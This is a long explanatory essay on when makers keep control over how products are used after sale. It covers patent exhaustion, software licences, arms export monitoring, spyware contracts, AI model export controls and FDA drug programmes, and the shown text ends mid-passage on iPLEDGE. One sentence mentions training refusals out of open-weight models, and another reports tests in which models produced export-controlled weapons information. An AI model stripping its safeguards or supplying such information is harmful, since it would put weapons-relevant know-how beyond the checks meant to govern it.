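# When should a technology's maker retain say over how its product is used?

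## What end-use restrictions are, and why a sale normally ends the maker's control

An end-use restriction is a limit on what people may do with a product after it leaves its maker. Governments place such limits on the weapons they allow to be exported, and regulators place them on some medicines. Software companies write them into license agreements, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish lists of prohibited uses. Most products are sold without such limits. Someone who buys a hammer or a van may put it to any lawful use and resell it to anyone without the manufacturer's permission.

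The maker produces the technology, the buyer acquires it, and the user operates it. The buyer and user are often the same person. But a ministry may buy technology that a soldier operates, and then the ministry's promise about how it will be used is only as reliable as its control over the soldier.

Safety warnings, laws on use and legal liability are easy to confuse with end-use restrictions. A safety warning only informs. A ladder's owner who stands on the top rung despite a label advising against it might weaken a later lawsuit over a fall, but breaks no duty to the manufacturer. A law on use, such as a speed limit, governs a kind of conduct, whatever the vehicle and however the driver came by it. States do also set true end-use restrictions, which are tied to particular goods and a particular deal, for instance when an export permit allows one shipment of rifles to one army for one purpose.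 Legal liability makes somebody pay for harm after it happens, which gives a maker a motive to want a say over use but no power to forbid any.

Refusing to sell a product is closely related to restricting its use, but a refusal imposes no conditions. The freedom to withhold a product does not by itself give a firm the right to control it after a sale. A medicine manufacturer argued roughly that it did before the U.S. Supreme Court in *Dr. Miles Medical Co. v. John D. Park & Sons* (1911), in defence of a scheme of fixed resale prices. According to *The New Servitudes* (Van Houweling, 2008), a history of restrictions that travel with property, the Court answered that any control a manufacturer has beyond its own sales must come from agreement, not from having made the product.

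### How a maker keeps a say

The simplest end-use restriction is a contract term. In *Contract-Wrapped Property*, D'Onfro (2024) imagines growers who sell heirloom rosebushes to a florist on condition that the florist never sells the roses in the growers' home state. If the florist breaks the promise, the growers can sue.

With a licence condition, a maker that owns a patent or copyright permits something the law would otherwise forbid, but only within limits. Going beyond those limits can infringe the patent or copyright, which is more serious than breaking a promise. In the 1930s the American Transformer Company held a licence to make and sell certain patented amplifiers for radio use only, and it infringed the patents when it sold some for use in cinemas.

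Restricted distribution instead limits who may sell the product. In *John D. Park & Sons v. Hartman*, a 1907 federal appeals case, a medicine manufacturer supplied only wholesalers who agreed to sell only to retailers on its approved list.

The remaining tools don't require a promise from anyone. A technical block builds the limit into the product. D'Onfro's example is Instant Ink, a subscription from the printer company HP. The plan HP recommends for households costs $5.99 a month and covers a hundred pages, after which HP's software locks any ink left in the cartridge. A maker can also withdraw service if its product depends on something it continues to supply, such as updates or a network connection. D'Onfro points out that electronics firms can disable working products with a software update and owe no refund. Farmers' disputes with manufacturers over tractor repair arise from a similar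 dependence.

These tools differ most in how they affect people who have no agreement with the maker. Enforcing a contract or licence requires a court, which acts after the event and must first find that the defendant had an obligation to the maker. A software lock stops whoever owns the printer, including someone who bought it second-hand and agreed to nothing.

Most of what matters about any restriction is who sets the limit, who enforces it, and who can override it. With Instant Ink, HP does all three, unless a court or a legislature steps in. With the roses, the growers set the limit and can waive it, but they need a judge to enforce it, and the judge can refuse. A limit that one firm sets, enforces and alone can lift amounts to private regulation, even if its wording is identical to that of a contract term that a judge would have to enforce.

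### Lexmark's toner cartridges

Under the default rule, called exhaustion, an authorised sale ends a patent or copyright owner's control over the particular item sold. The leading modern statement of the rule is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017).

Lexmark makes toner cartridges for printers and owns patents on their components. Other companies, known as remanufacturers, buy empty cartridges, refill them and sell them for less than Lexmark's new ones. Lexmark responded by letting customers either pay full price for a cartridge with no restrictions or join its "Return Program" and pay about 20 per cent less. Return Program customers owned their cartridges but signed a contract to use them only once and not to transfer the empties to anyone but Lexmark. A microchip on each of these cartridges blocked reuse after the toner ran out.

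Neither Lexmark's contract term nor its chip stopped the remanufacturers. They found ways around the chip, and they weren't parties to the contracts, which Lexmark had made with the original customers. In 2010 Lexmark therefore sued a group of them, including Impression Products, for patent infringement. It argued that it had expressly withheld permission to reuse these cartridges, so anyone who refilled and resold one infringed its patents.

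The Court rejected this, 8–0. It held that Lexmark's patent rights in each cartridge ended at the moment of sale, whatever the customer had signed. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, treated exhaustion as a limit on the patent right itself, which leaves the seller no patent rights to hold back after a sale, however clear its notice. The court below, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, had treated exhaustion as a presumption, under which a sale normally carries authority to use and resell the item, but a seller can hold some of that authority back by saying so clearly.

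Lexmark had also sued over cartridges first sold abroad and then imported, and it lost on those too, by a vote of 7–1 according to Jason Rantanen's tally on a patent-law blog. Justice Ginsburg dissented only on this point, reasoning that a sale abroad is outside the American patent system and so cannot use up American rights.

The decision did not change contract law, so Lexmark's single-use term may have been enforceable against the customers who signed it. But the law firm Ropes & Gray observed in *Supreme Court Holds That Patent Exhaustion Applies to All Sales* (2017) that the case shows the practical limits of enforcing such a term. The contract did not bind the people refilling the cartridges, and few companies want to sue their own customers over an empty one.

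Copyright has a matching rule, the first-sale doctrine. In *Bobbs-Merrill v. Straus*, a publisher had printed a notice in its books saying that any dealer who sold them for less than a dollar would infringe the copyright. The Supreme Court rejected this claim in 1908, and Congress later wrote the doctrine into the Copyright Act. In both fields, exhaustion lets owners use and resell the copy or item they have but gives them no right to make new ones, so the buyer of a novel may resell it but may not print more copies.

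### Conditions that follow goods from hand to hand

Exhaustion reflects a much older suspicion of restrictions that outlast a sale. In *Lexmark*, the Court cited Lord Coke, who wrote in 1628 that a restriction on the resale or use of an item after its sale was void because it was "against Trade and Traffique". Coke was objecting to something close to what lawyers now call a servitude, an obligation attached to property that binds each new owner, whether or not that owner agreed to it.

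Land is often sold with conditions that bind later owners, known as servitudes. A couple might keep half their plot and sell the other half on condition that nobody hunts there. If they record the condition properly, it also binds later buyers, and the couple can enforce it in court. English judges opened the way in *Tulk v. Moxhay* (1848), which enforced such conditions against later owners who knew of them when they bought. Another English court extended the reasoning to movable goods in 1858, but by 1904 English judges were refusing to enforce minimum prices printed on tobacco packets and boxes of rubber heel pads, even though the retailers had read the notices. American courts took the same line. In *Hartman*, the medicine case, Judge Lurton wrote that a condition on use or resale cannot follow an ordinary object to a later buyer merely because that buyer knows about it.

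The legal scholar Zechariah Chafee complained in *Equitable Servitudes on Chattels* (1928) that the English cases gave no adequate reason for treating goods differently from land. He was open to enforcing some restrictions on goods. By 1956 he was more cautious, and he thought the policy of keeping goods mobile gave courts stronger grounds to hesitate. A few courts have enforced such restrictions, as he first suggested. In a 1959 California case, a dealer bought damaged containers of Kraft fruit salad and promised to repackage them to protect the brand. The dealer then resold them to a buyer who did not repackage them, and the court held that buyer to the promise. According to D'Onfro, such cases remain very rare.

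### Why the law lets go

The reason judges give most readily for ending a maker's control at the sale is that it allows free resale. The *Lexmark* opinion uses the example of a shop that repairs and sells used cars, in a passage that Vehicle Service Pros' *Impression Products v. Lexmark* reprints for the motor trade. The shop can do business because the people who bring in cars own them outright. A car contains thousands of parts. If each parts manufacturer kept its patent rights after the first sale, any of them could forbid resale and sue the shop, which could not easily find out which manufacturers had imposed such a ban.

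That example also shows the second reason, which is the difficulty of finding hidden conditions. A buyer of land can look up what binds a plot in a public register, but no comparable register exists for toner or telephones. Defenders of these restrictions argue that a condition printed on the object tells the buyer what he is getting. Van Houweling answers that buyers of cheap things do not study labels and would be foolish to spend the time. In a 1917 case about a notice fixed to record players, the Supreme Court similarly remarked that hardly any purchaser would read the notice and even fewer would understand it. The restrictions also affect people who never meet a restricted object, because once some second-hand printers carry binding conditions, every buyer of a second-hand printer has to check. Labels reduce that effort without removing it, and for an item worth twenty dollars even a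 little effort may prevent the sale.

Competition is the third reason, and some think it is the only one that matters. The sceptical cases in Van Houweling's history all concerned minimum prices, sales territories or "tying", where a maker sells a machine on condition that the owner buys supplies from the same firm. In 1912 the Supreme Court let a patent owner do this, enforcing a notice on a mimeograph, an office duplicating machine, that limited the owner to the maker's own stencils, paper and ink. It overruled that decision in 1917 in a case about film projectors. On one reading, the courts were fighting monopoly, and a restriction that does not harm competition should be enforceable. The Federal Circuit took that view in *Mallinckrodt v. Medipart* (1992), holding that a patent owner could enforce a "single use only" condition on a medical device so long as the condition did not violate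 competition law. Van Houweling called that reading "at best ahistorical", since the old opinions also worried about confusion and obstacles to trade. *Lexmark* supports her, because the Court refused to let patent law enforce another single-use condition and did not first ask whether it harmed competition.

The fourth reason is the owner's autonomy. An authoritative American summary of property law describes a parent who gives a son an heirloom diamond ring and forbids him to transfer it until he is engaged. The restraint is invalid, so the son may sell the ring immediately, and the parent can rely only on family feeling to stop him. D'Onfro compares the broader worry to feudalism. If sellers can attach lasting conditions to everything they sell, a few parties will control how goods are used, and nominal owners will hold their goods on someone else's terms. Conditions also become outdated.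 Van Houweling imagines the buyer of a laser printer who hardly notices a term requiring new, non-recycled cartridges. Recycling then improves, the term becomes a nuisance, nobody wants the printer second-hand, and a working machine is thrown away.

The case against the default is stronger than this list suggests. Lexmark's customers were adults who accepted a promise in exchange for a fifth off the price. If such promises are hard to enforce, later customers may lose the discount. It is also odd to defend people's autonomy by limiting what they can agree to. Conditions can also protect outsiders, which is why the law came to tolerate them on land, where neighbours could bind themselves and all later buyers to keep tanneries off the street. A maker that forbids a harmful use might say it is doing the same. The leading cases were about the maker's revenue, so they show how courts treat a firm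 protecting its margins but offer little direct guidance on one trying to prevent an injury.

The reasons for the default are also stronger for some products than for others, and strongest for cheap goods that are resold many times. A government department that negotiates for months over one expensive system can read the terms and will probably never resell it. The arguments about resale and hidden conditions barely apply to that buyer, but those about competition and the buyer's freedom to run its own affairs still do.

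### Licences and services

Exhaustion requires a sale, so a maker that never sells its product never triggers it. The Court explained in *Lexmark* that a sale passes title to an object, whereas a patent licence passes no title and only relaxes the patent owner's right to exclude. The owner can therefore give up as few of its rights as it pleases. A licence to manufacture can bind the manufacturer, but as the law firm Haynes Boone noted in its summary of the ruling, it does not let anyone use patent law to restrict the people who buy the manufactured goods. The amplifiers sold to cinemas were an exception. The Supreme Court held the buyer liable in 1938 because the sale was outside the licence and the buyer knew it.

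Software makers have a broader way to keep control after a sale. In *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that running a program copies it into the computer's working memory, and that this copy can infringe copyright. Users therefore need permission to run a program, even on a computer they own. The maker gives that permission through a licence, which can include whatever terms it likes. D'Onfro reports that scholars have been uniformly hostile to the decision, but almost all software now comes with a licence, including the software in refrigerators.

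In the Ninth Circuit, whether a customer owns a copy or only licenses it depends on a test from *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010). The customer is a licensee if the maker's terms describe the deal as a licence, significantly limit transfer of the software, and impose notable restrictions on its use. Oddly, this means a maker can escape first sale by being more restrictive. In its *Software-Enabled Consumer Products Study*, sent to Congress in December 2016, the U.S. Copyright Office was unconcerned, because it had found little sign of makers using licences to stop people reselling ordinary consumer goods. Project DISCO, a technology-policy site, thought the Office was playing the problem down, though it acknowledged that the licence restrictions on resale in the evidence concerned business-grade equipment. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2017) noted that some courts have refused to enforce these licences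 at all.

In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit limited when breaking a software licence counts as copyright infringement. The case concerned Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft for users while they were away. Blizzard, the game's maker, banned such programs in its terms of use and argued that players who ran Glider infringed its copyright. *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011), by the law firm Proskauer, explains that the court held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the forbidden act goes beyond the licence and also involves a right that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or altering the work. Glider neither copied nor altered the game. The ban on it was therefore a covenant, meaning a plain promise, and Sookman's *Teachings from the Blizzard WoW case* (2010) concludes that Blizzard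 could pursue a breach only under contract law. Without that limit, any software firm could turn conduct it disliked into copyright infringement by listing it in the licence.

Providing a service avoids exhaustion even more simply. A customer who pays for access to something on the maker's own computers receives no object or copy to resell, and the maker can enforce its terms by closing the account.

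### A drone over a protest

Suppose the maker of a camera drone sells one to a land surveyor under a contract that forbids flying it over a protest. Two years later the surveyor sells the drone to a private security firm, which flies it over a protest march. What can the maker do?

The contract binds only the surveyor, because the security firm did not sign it. The maker may have no claim even against the surveyor. If the clause says only that the surveyor will not fly the drone over protests, reselling the drone does not break it. The maker needed a further clause requiring the surveyor to get the same promise from the next buyer. If the surveyor ignored such a clause, the maker could claim money from the surveyor, though its loss from one flight over a march would be hard to quantify. The security firm is like the wedding planner D'Onfro adds to her rose story, who buys flowers from the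 florist while knowing about the florist's promise to the growers. The growers have no contract with the planner. They might sue the planner for interference with contract, but they would have to show that the planner knew of the promise and deliberately brought about the breach, and they would probably get damages rather than the court order they wanted. The drone maker would face the same obstacles in suing the security firm.

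Even if the maker holds fifty patents on the rotors and the camera mount, it cannot use them to control what the security firm does with the drone, because the sale to the surveyor exhausted the maker's patent rights in it. This would be true even if the maker could prove that the security firm had read a notice on the casing restricting the drone's use.

The drone also runs on firmware, its built-in software, which gives the maker more legal options. Suppose the firmware licence repeats the ban on use at protests. Under *MDY* the ban is almost certainly a covenant, so breaking it is not infringement, because a drone copies no more code over a march than over a wheat field. But if the licence is also non-transferable, the maker can argue, under the reasoning in *MAI*, that the security firm has no permission to run the firmware anywhere. That would ground the drone for all purposes, not just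 at protests, and the security firm would answer that it owns both the drone and the copy of the firmware that came with it.

The maker can best bind a later owner by getting a new agreement. If the drone will not take off until its owner opens an app and taps "I agree", the security firm becomes a party to the terms itself. In practice, most of the reach of software licences over second-hand goods comes from agreements like this. Some firms have tried to bind later owners without one. Tamko, a maker of roofing shingles, wraps each package in a contract that is written to bind the owner of the building and even people who buy the house within the first five years. The shingles contain no software, and D'Onfro reports with some alarm that Tamko keeps winning in court. One appeals court held the homeowner to the contract by treating the original purchaser as the homeowner's agent. That reasoning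 would be hard to apply to the drone, because a surveyor who buys equipment for his own use isn't acting as anyone's agent.

The maker could also program the drone to refuse to enter certain airspace, which would stop the security firm regardless of what it had signed. But the locations of marches change, so someone at the company would have to keep a current list of them and send it to every drone. The maker would then be deciding week by week where other people's aircraft may fly, rather than enforcing a condition of sale.

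### AI models

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that runs them. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights using huge amounts of text or other data until the model's output is useful. The finished weights are a file that can be copied to any number of machines.

Which of the tools above are available to the developer depends on where the model's file is stored. A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, and customers send it requests over a network. This is the service case, in which the developer sells no copy, so exhaustion never arises. The developer can also refuse a request or close an account.

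An installed model is a copy on a customer's or contractor's system, which the developer may be unable to access. Much as with the surveyor's drone, the terms of use bind whoever signed them, but the developer may not learn of a breach.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download it, run it and alter it, including by training away any refusals the developer built in. The developer's only remaining control is the licence, and lawyers have not settled whether copyright protects weights. If it does not, and someone gets the file from a third party without accepting any terms, its position is about the same as Lexmark's was with the remanufacturers, because the only promise the developer has was made by somebody else.

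## Arms exports: the state keeps the say

A company that sold machine guns abroad and relied on its own contract to control them would have the same problem as Lexmark. The buyer could hand the guns to another army, which would have promised the company nothing. In practice, the company's government decides who may buy the guns, gets a promise from the buyer, and keeps a veto over later transfers.

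American weapons reach foreign armies by two main routes. In a direct commercial sale, the manufacturer sells to the foreign buyer under a licence from the State Department. In a Foreign Military Sale, the US government makes the deal with the foreign government. The State Department approves each Foreign Military Sale, while the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), part of the Defense Department, runs the programme and oversees the agreements (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

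### One shipment of machine guns

Suppose an American company agrees to sell two hundred machine guns directly to the army of a friendly country. The company must register with the State Department's arms-export office, the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, and then apply for a licence for this particular deal. In its application, it lists the guns, the army, the purpose and the companies that will handle the shipment. Officials check the parties against a watch list of about 295,000 entities. They may also ask an embassy to find out whether the buyer exists and placed the order.

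The regulations classify machine guns as significant military equipment, so the company also needs an end-user certificate. The certificate states who will use the goods and for what, and the signers promise that the goods will not go to anyone else without consent. The army, the American company and any foreign firm that receives the shipment on the army's behalf all sign it. The State Department can also require the foreign government to sign.

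If the department approves the sale, it can attach conditions to the licence. The company then ships the guns with a notice on the invoice that the recipient may not resell or transfer them without US approval. Courts refused to enforce similar notices on books and tobacco, but the US government doesn't need a court to accept that such a condition binds later owners, because it has a statute and can refuse the next sale.

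Three years later the army buys newer guns and wants to give the old ones to a neighbouring country. Although it owns them outright, it still needs the State Department's written approval. Moving weapons within one government can also cause problems. In January 2023 American officials looked into a foreign government that had moved military vehicles between its units. They decided this wasn't a violation but did need correcting, and they were still working on it more than two years later.

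The manufacturer mostly handles paperwork. It applies for the licence, signs the certificate and keeps records of the deal for five years after the licence expires. It seldom adds its own conditions on how the army may use the guns, and it can't waive the government's. The State Department sets and enforces those conditions, and can lift them.

In a Foreign Military Sale, the buyer makes its promises directly to the US government. DSCA's *Golden Sentry End-Use Monitoring Program* lists four. The buyer must use the weapons only for their intended purpose, get written consent before transferring them, guard them about as well as the United States would, and let American officials observe how it uses them. The intended purpose can be very broad. If an agreement names no purposes, the Arms Export Control Act supplies a list that includes internal security and legitimate self-defence, which would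 cover most of the purposes armies claim.

### What the checks find, and what they miss

Two programmes check whether buyers keep these promises. The State Department's Blue Lantern covers direct commercial sales, and the Defense Department's Golden Sentry covers Foreign Military Sales, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*. Officials can run a Blue Lantern check on any licensed export under the Code of Federal Regulations' *End-use monitoring*, but they start only a few hundred a year.

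In fiscal year 2025, State Department officials started more than 390 end-use checks in 82 countries, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the department's annual report. They closed more than 350 cases and judged 27 per cent unfavourable, down from more than a third the year before. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In another 20, officials could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in 9 they could not confirm that a foreign party existed.

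This does not mean that a quarter of American arms exports go astray, because officials use the watch list to pick out deals for possible checks, so the sample leans towards suspicious ones. Some checks also take place before the department grants a licence, when a bad result can still stop the export. The regional figures are even less reliable. The unfavourable rate in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 to 50 per cent in a year, but the region accounted for only 4 per cent of new checks, so a few cases could have caused the rise.

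Under Golden Sentry, American military staff at an embassy must make at least one routine check of ordinary equipment each quarter, often while visiting a base for another reason. For sensitive items such as night-vision devices and certain missiles, they must inspect storage sites and count the items by serial number every year. The National Law Review reported more than 2,000 checks covering over 217,000 items in fiscal year 2020, but gave no rate of unfavourable findings.

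Audits from the two largest recent wars give some idea of how well the counting works. Noury (2025), reporting for *Defense News*, described an audit in which the Pentagon's inspector general found records for only 44 per cent of the closely monitored items in Israel in November 2024, down from 69 per cent before the war in Gaza. The auditors blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. But the same office, DoD OIG, found that compliance with inventory rules in Ukraine rose during the war, from 40 per cent in June 2023 to 88 per cent in May 2024, even as the number of monitored items grew by 81 per cent. Some of that improvement may rest on Ukraine's own counts, because since 2022 the rules have let governments in war zones do inventories themselves and report the results.

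Counting weapons also doesn't show how an army uses them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already concluded in 2022 that Golden Sentry's checks were not designed to detect use for forbidden purposes. An inspector can see that a missile is still in its container, but if the missile is gone, the inspector can't tell whether it hit a tank or a hospital. In a letter published by Vote Smart, Senators Warren, Sanders and Lee quoted the Pentagon as saying that monitoring how armies use transferred weapons in operations was "not feasible", citing the volume of weapons, a shortage of staff and the danger of sending them into combat zones.

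The State Department often does little even when somebody reports a problem. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) examined a Defense Department list of 158 possible violations, all from government-to-government transfers. For 76 of them, the list did not record the status or findings of the State Department's investigation. In one case, an adversary had reportedly obtained an American anti-tank missile. The list included the missile's serial number and marked the case closed, but the official responsible told GAO he had never investigated it. Another official could not remember a report that a military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation.

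Since 2019 the department has reported three violations to Congress. GAO also picked twelve incidents for closer study and found that US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while those incidents were under investigation. Some embassy staff may hold back reports for fear of upsetting relations with the host government.

Vague terms also make limits hard to enforce. In one of the twelve incidents, the department decided that a foreign government had not misused an aircraft, because the sales agreement had never clearly defined the limits on its use. After confirming one unauthorised transfer, the department did pause military aid to the country and redirect millions of dollars. But a supplier state that wants to keep an ally has reasons to overlook a broken promise, just as a company has reasons not to sue a good customer.

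### Switzerland and the Gepard ammunition

A ban on re-exporting weapons can work without inspections if the buyer values its reputation. In spring 2022, Germany was preparing to give Ukraine its Gepard anti-aircraft tanks. It had Swiss-made 35-millimetre ammunition for them, but had promised Switzerland not to pass it on without permission. Germany asked twice to send about 12,400 rounds, and Switzerland refused both times. Swiss law barred arms exports to countries at war, and the Swiss government argued that neutrality required it to treat Russia and Ukraine alike. It also refused requests from Denmark to send Swiss-made armoured vehicles and from Spain to send anti-aircraft guns.

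The rounds were in German depots, and Switzerland had no way to stop Germany from shipping them. Germany complied anyway and paid the manufacturer Rheinmetall to make new ammunition in Germany. The veto delayed the supply of ammunition but did not end it. It also hurt Swiss arms firms, which had not asked for it and could not lift it. They complained that European governments now saw Swiss weapons as a risky purchase.

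In December 2025 the Swiss parliament voted to make it easier to sell arms to 25 mostly Western countries, even if they were at war, and to relax the general requirement that buyers promise not to pass Swiss weapons on. Opponents said they would force a referendum. Defenders of the old rule could fairly answer that a neutral country's veto means little if the country drops it whenever a friendly buyer objects. But a country that uses its veto in a crisis gives buyers a reason to find another supplier, and so would a private company.

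### Spyware and two sets of conditions

Makers of spyware, software that secretly reads the contents of a phone, do set their own conditions. The Israeli firm NSO Group sells its Pegasus spyware to governments and needs an export licence from Israel's defence ministry for each sale. NSO's contracts also allowed customers to use Pegasus only to prevent and investigate terrorism and serious crime. In 2021 the company said it had turned down about $300 million of business on human-rights grounds and had cut off five customers for misuse since 2016. Court papers unsealed in 2024 put the number of customers cut off at ten.

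These terms did not prevent serious abuse. In July 2021 a group of news organisations reported that governments had used Pegasus against journalists, activists and politicians. NSO disputed much of the reporting. That November the US Commerce Department restricted American exports to NSO, finding that it had supplied spyware to governments that used it to target such people. WhatsApp had already sued NSO over attacks on about 1,400 of its users. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages. The judge later cut the award to about $4 million and ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp.

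NSO argued that governments operate Pegasus and that it cannot see whom they target. If so, it could learn of a breach only after the harm was done, when a victim, a researcher or a journalist exposed it. WhatsApp's lawyers argued that NSO's own system did nearly all the work once a customer had entered a phone number, which would make the company much more directly involved. NSO was also paid by the customers it was supposed to police. The state's licence did not reliably make up for these problems. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that NSO had cancelled its Saudi contract after the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and that Israel's government then encouraged it to resume the work.

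Paragon, another Israeli spyware firm, went further in 2025. That January WhatsApp warned some 90 people, including journalists and activists, that someone had targeted them with Paragon's spyware, Graphite. One was Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage. Paragon's terms forbade using Graphite against journalists, and within days newspapers reported that Paragon had ended its contract with Italy. The company later said it had offered the Italian government a way to find out whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato, and had ended the contract when the government declined.

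Italian officials said the split was mutual and objected that the proposed check could expose secret operations. In June 2025 a parliamentary committee reported that Italy's intelligence services had lawfully used Graphite against activists from a migrant-rescue group. It found no evidence that they had used it against Cancellato. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, then found traces of Graphite on the phone of another Fanpage journalist.

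Unlike a company that has already delivered two hundred machine guns, Paragon could withdraw because its customers depended on it for continuing service. But ending the contract did not establish who had targeted Cancellato, and Paragon could not investigate properly without the cooperation of the customer it suspected. Italy had a serious argument for refusing to cooperate, because a government that lets a foreign company inspect its surveillance records exposes its secrets to that company and perhaps to the company's own government.

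### "Arms makers do not tell the military how to fight"

People who think AI developers should not restrict military use often compare them with arms makers. They point out that weapons manufacturers supply their own government without conditions on use, and argue that this is right because governments, unlike companies, answer to voters and courts for their use of force. If an AI model sold to the military is like any other military product, they conclude, its developer should not set conditions either. The comparison bears directly on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic.

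The factual premise is largely true. The maker of the machine guns sets no rules of engagement, and the state sets the conditions on how the maker's exports are used. A sale to the maker's own government doesn't require an end-user certificate.

The case for keeping suppliers out of military decisions is also strong. An army relies on products from thousands of firms. If each could forbid certain operations, a commander would have to clear a plan with all of them, much as the car-repair shop in *Lexmark* would have had to consult every parts manufacturer. A firm that could veto targets would also be making foreign policy without being elected.

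But arms makers can also decline to sell, which the comparison leaves out. In 2016 the American manufacturer Textron stopped making cluster bombs, weapons that scatter many small explosives over a wide area, citing falling orders and the political climate. The decision was not generally seen as an attempt to command the air force. A firm that may refuse a sale may also offer to sell on conditions, and the government can reject them and buy elsewhere. Arms makers cannot always refuse, however, because the Defense Production Act lets the US government require firms to accept certain orders and fill them first.

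Defenders of the comparison can answer that a refusal to sell is easier for a military to handle than a condition on use, because it can plan without the product. A military that has built its operations around the product may discover during a crisis that the supplier reads a restriction more broadly than the military does. This is a good argument against vague conditions and against letting the supplier alone decide what they mean, but a weaker one against a narrow limit that both sides understood when they signed.

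The weakest premise is that an AI model is like any other military product. A manufacturer usually builds a missile to the military's specification for a small number of known uses. A general-purpose AI model can draft a supply order, search intercepted messages or help choose targets, though its developer did not design it for any one of these tasks. Some weapons also depend on their makers after delivery, as modern fighter aircraft do for software. The arms trade does show that a military can buy most of what it needs without accepting suppliers' conditions on use, but that is no reason to bar suppliers from asking for them.

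### Export controls on AI models

In June 2026 the US government used its export powers to restrict access to two AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter containing the order gave no details of the government's security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order "unprecedented".

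Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, Americans included, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. The machine-gun maker names its buyer before anything ships, but the developer of a hosted model may know some customers only as accounts, and users can lie about where they are. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

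Export law may apply to AI companies even without a special order. Providing controlled technical information to a foreigner can count as an export, whether a person or a machine wrote it. In tests described in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, models from four American developers each produced information that would probably need an export licence in at least one weapons category. The article argues that the developer of a hosted model is probably the legal exporter, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards apply. If so, an AI developer already has duties like an arms maker's. But classifying one piece of information can take an expert hours, and the developer would have to judge each answer in moments, without a reliable way to identify the recipient. The article criticises the State and Commerce Departments for not having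 issued authoritative guidance.

The administration feared that people could use the two models to find and exploit weaknesses in software, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. That is a serious reason to act quickly, because a foreign attacker could use a hosted model without any goods crossing a border. But EFF thought the order was unjustified. It pointed out that models with similar abilities faced no such controls, and it suspected that the government might be punishing a company that had resisted the Pentagon. It also argued, as it had when it fought export rules on encryption in the 1990s, that restricting access to software threatens free speech. Its complaint about unequal treatment is hard to dismiss, since the letter to Anthropic did not explain why these two models were different.

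The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a security review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) quoted the company as planning to restore access from the next day. The order had lasted eighteen days, and lifting it did not establish a general rule about which models need an export licence. In May 2025, the Trump administration had abandoned an earlier attempt at such a rule, which dated from that January and would have extended controls to model weights. EFF described a voluntary system for other advanced models, in which the government encourages developers to submit them for cybersecurity testing 30 days before release.

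## Prescription drugs: control that the regulator orders and the maker runs

American arms manufacturers leave most of the checking to the government, but for the riskiest prescription drugs, the government makes the manufacturer do it. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, decides that a drug needs restrictions, the manufacturer must build and run the system that enforces them. Congress created this arrangement, the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), in 2007. Most drugs don't have one. Brown, Kesselheim and Sarpatwari (2023), in *Analysis of risk evaluation and mitigation strategies for teratogenic drugs*, counted 62 programmes in September 2021, 11 of which aimed to prevent birth defects.

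### When the FDA can require a programme

Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, the FDA can require a REMS if it decides a drug needs one for its benefits to outweigh its risks. It must consider how many people will probably take the drug and for how long, how serious their disease is, how much the drug is expected to help, how bad the side effects are, and whether the drug is a new kind of molecule. It can also impose a REMS on a drug already on sale if new safety information emerges. The manufacturer then normally has 120 days to propose one.

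A mild REMS may require only a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. The strongest requirements, known as "elements to assure safe use", control who gets the drug. The FDA can require the doctors who prescribe it and the pharmacies that dispense it to be specially certified, much as some AI developers open their most capable models only to vetted customers. It can limit dispensing to hospitals, or require evidence such as a laboratory result before a patient receives each supply. It can also require monitoring and a register of patients.

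The FDA may use these elements only for an effective drug that it would otherwise refuse to approve or take off the market. The elements must be proportionate to a specific risk listed on the drug's label and must not unduly burden patients, especially those who are seriously ill or live far from a clinic. The FDA has 30 days to publish its reasons.

The manufacturer must assess the programme after 18 months, after three years and in the seventh year. It can propose changes at any time and can take a dispute about particular elements to a board of government scientists and clinicians. But it can't ask the board to overturn the decision to require a REMS.

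### One patient's path to isotretinoin

Isotretinoin, first sold as Accutane in 1982, treats severe acne that leaves scars, but even a short exposure during pregnancy can cause severe birth defects. Its programme, iPLEDGE, is the largest REMS, with more than 300,000 new patients a year according to the FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023).

Suppose a 24-year-old woman wants the drug. Her dermatologist must be certified, which requires reading a guide, agreeing to the rules and renewing that agreement every year. The dermatologist explains the risks, enrols her in a central database as someone who can become pregnant, and signs a form with her. She takes a pregnancy test and starts using two forms of contraception, or commits to abstinence. About a month later, and at least 19 days after the first test, she takes a second test.

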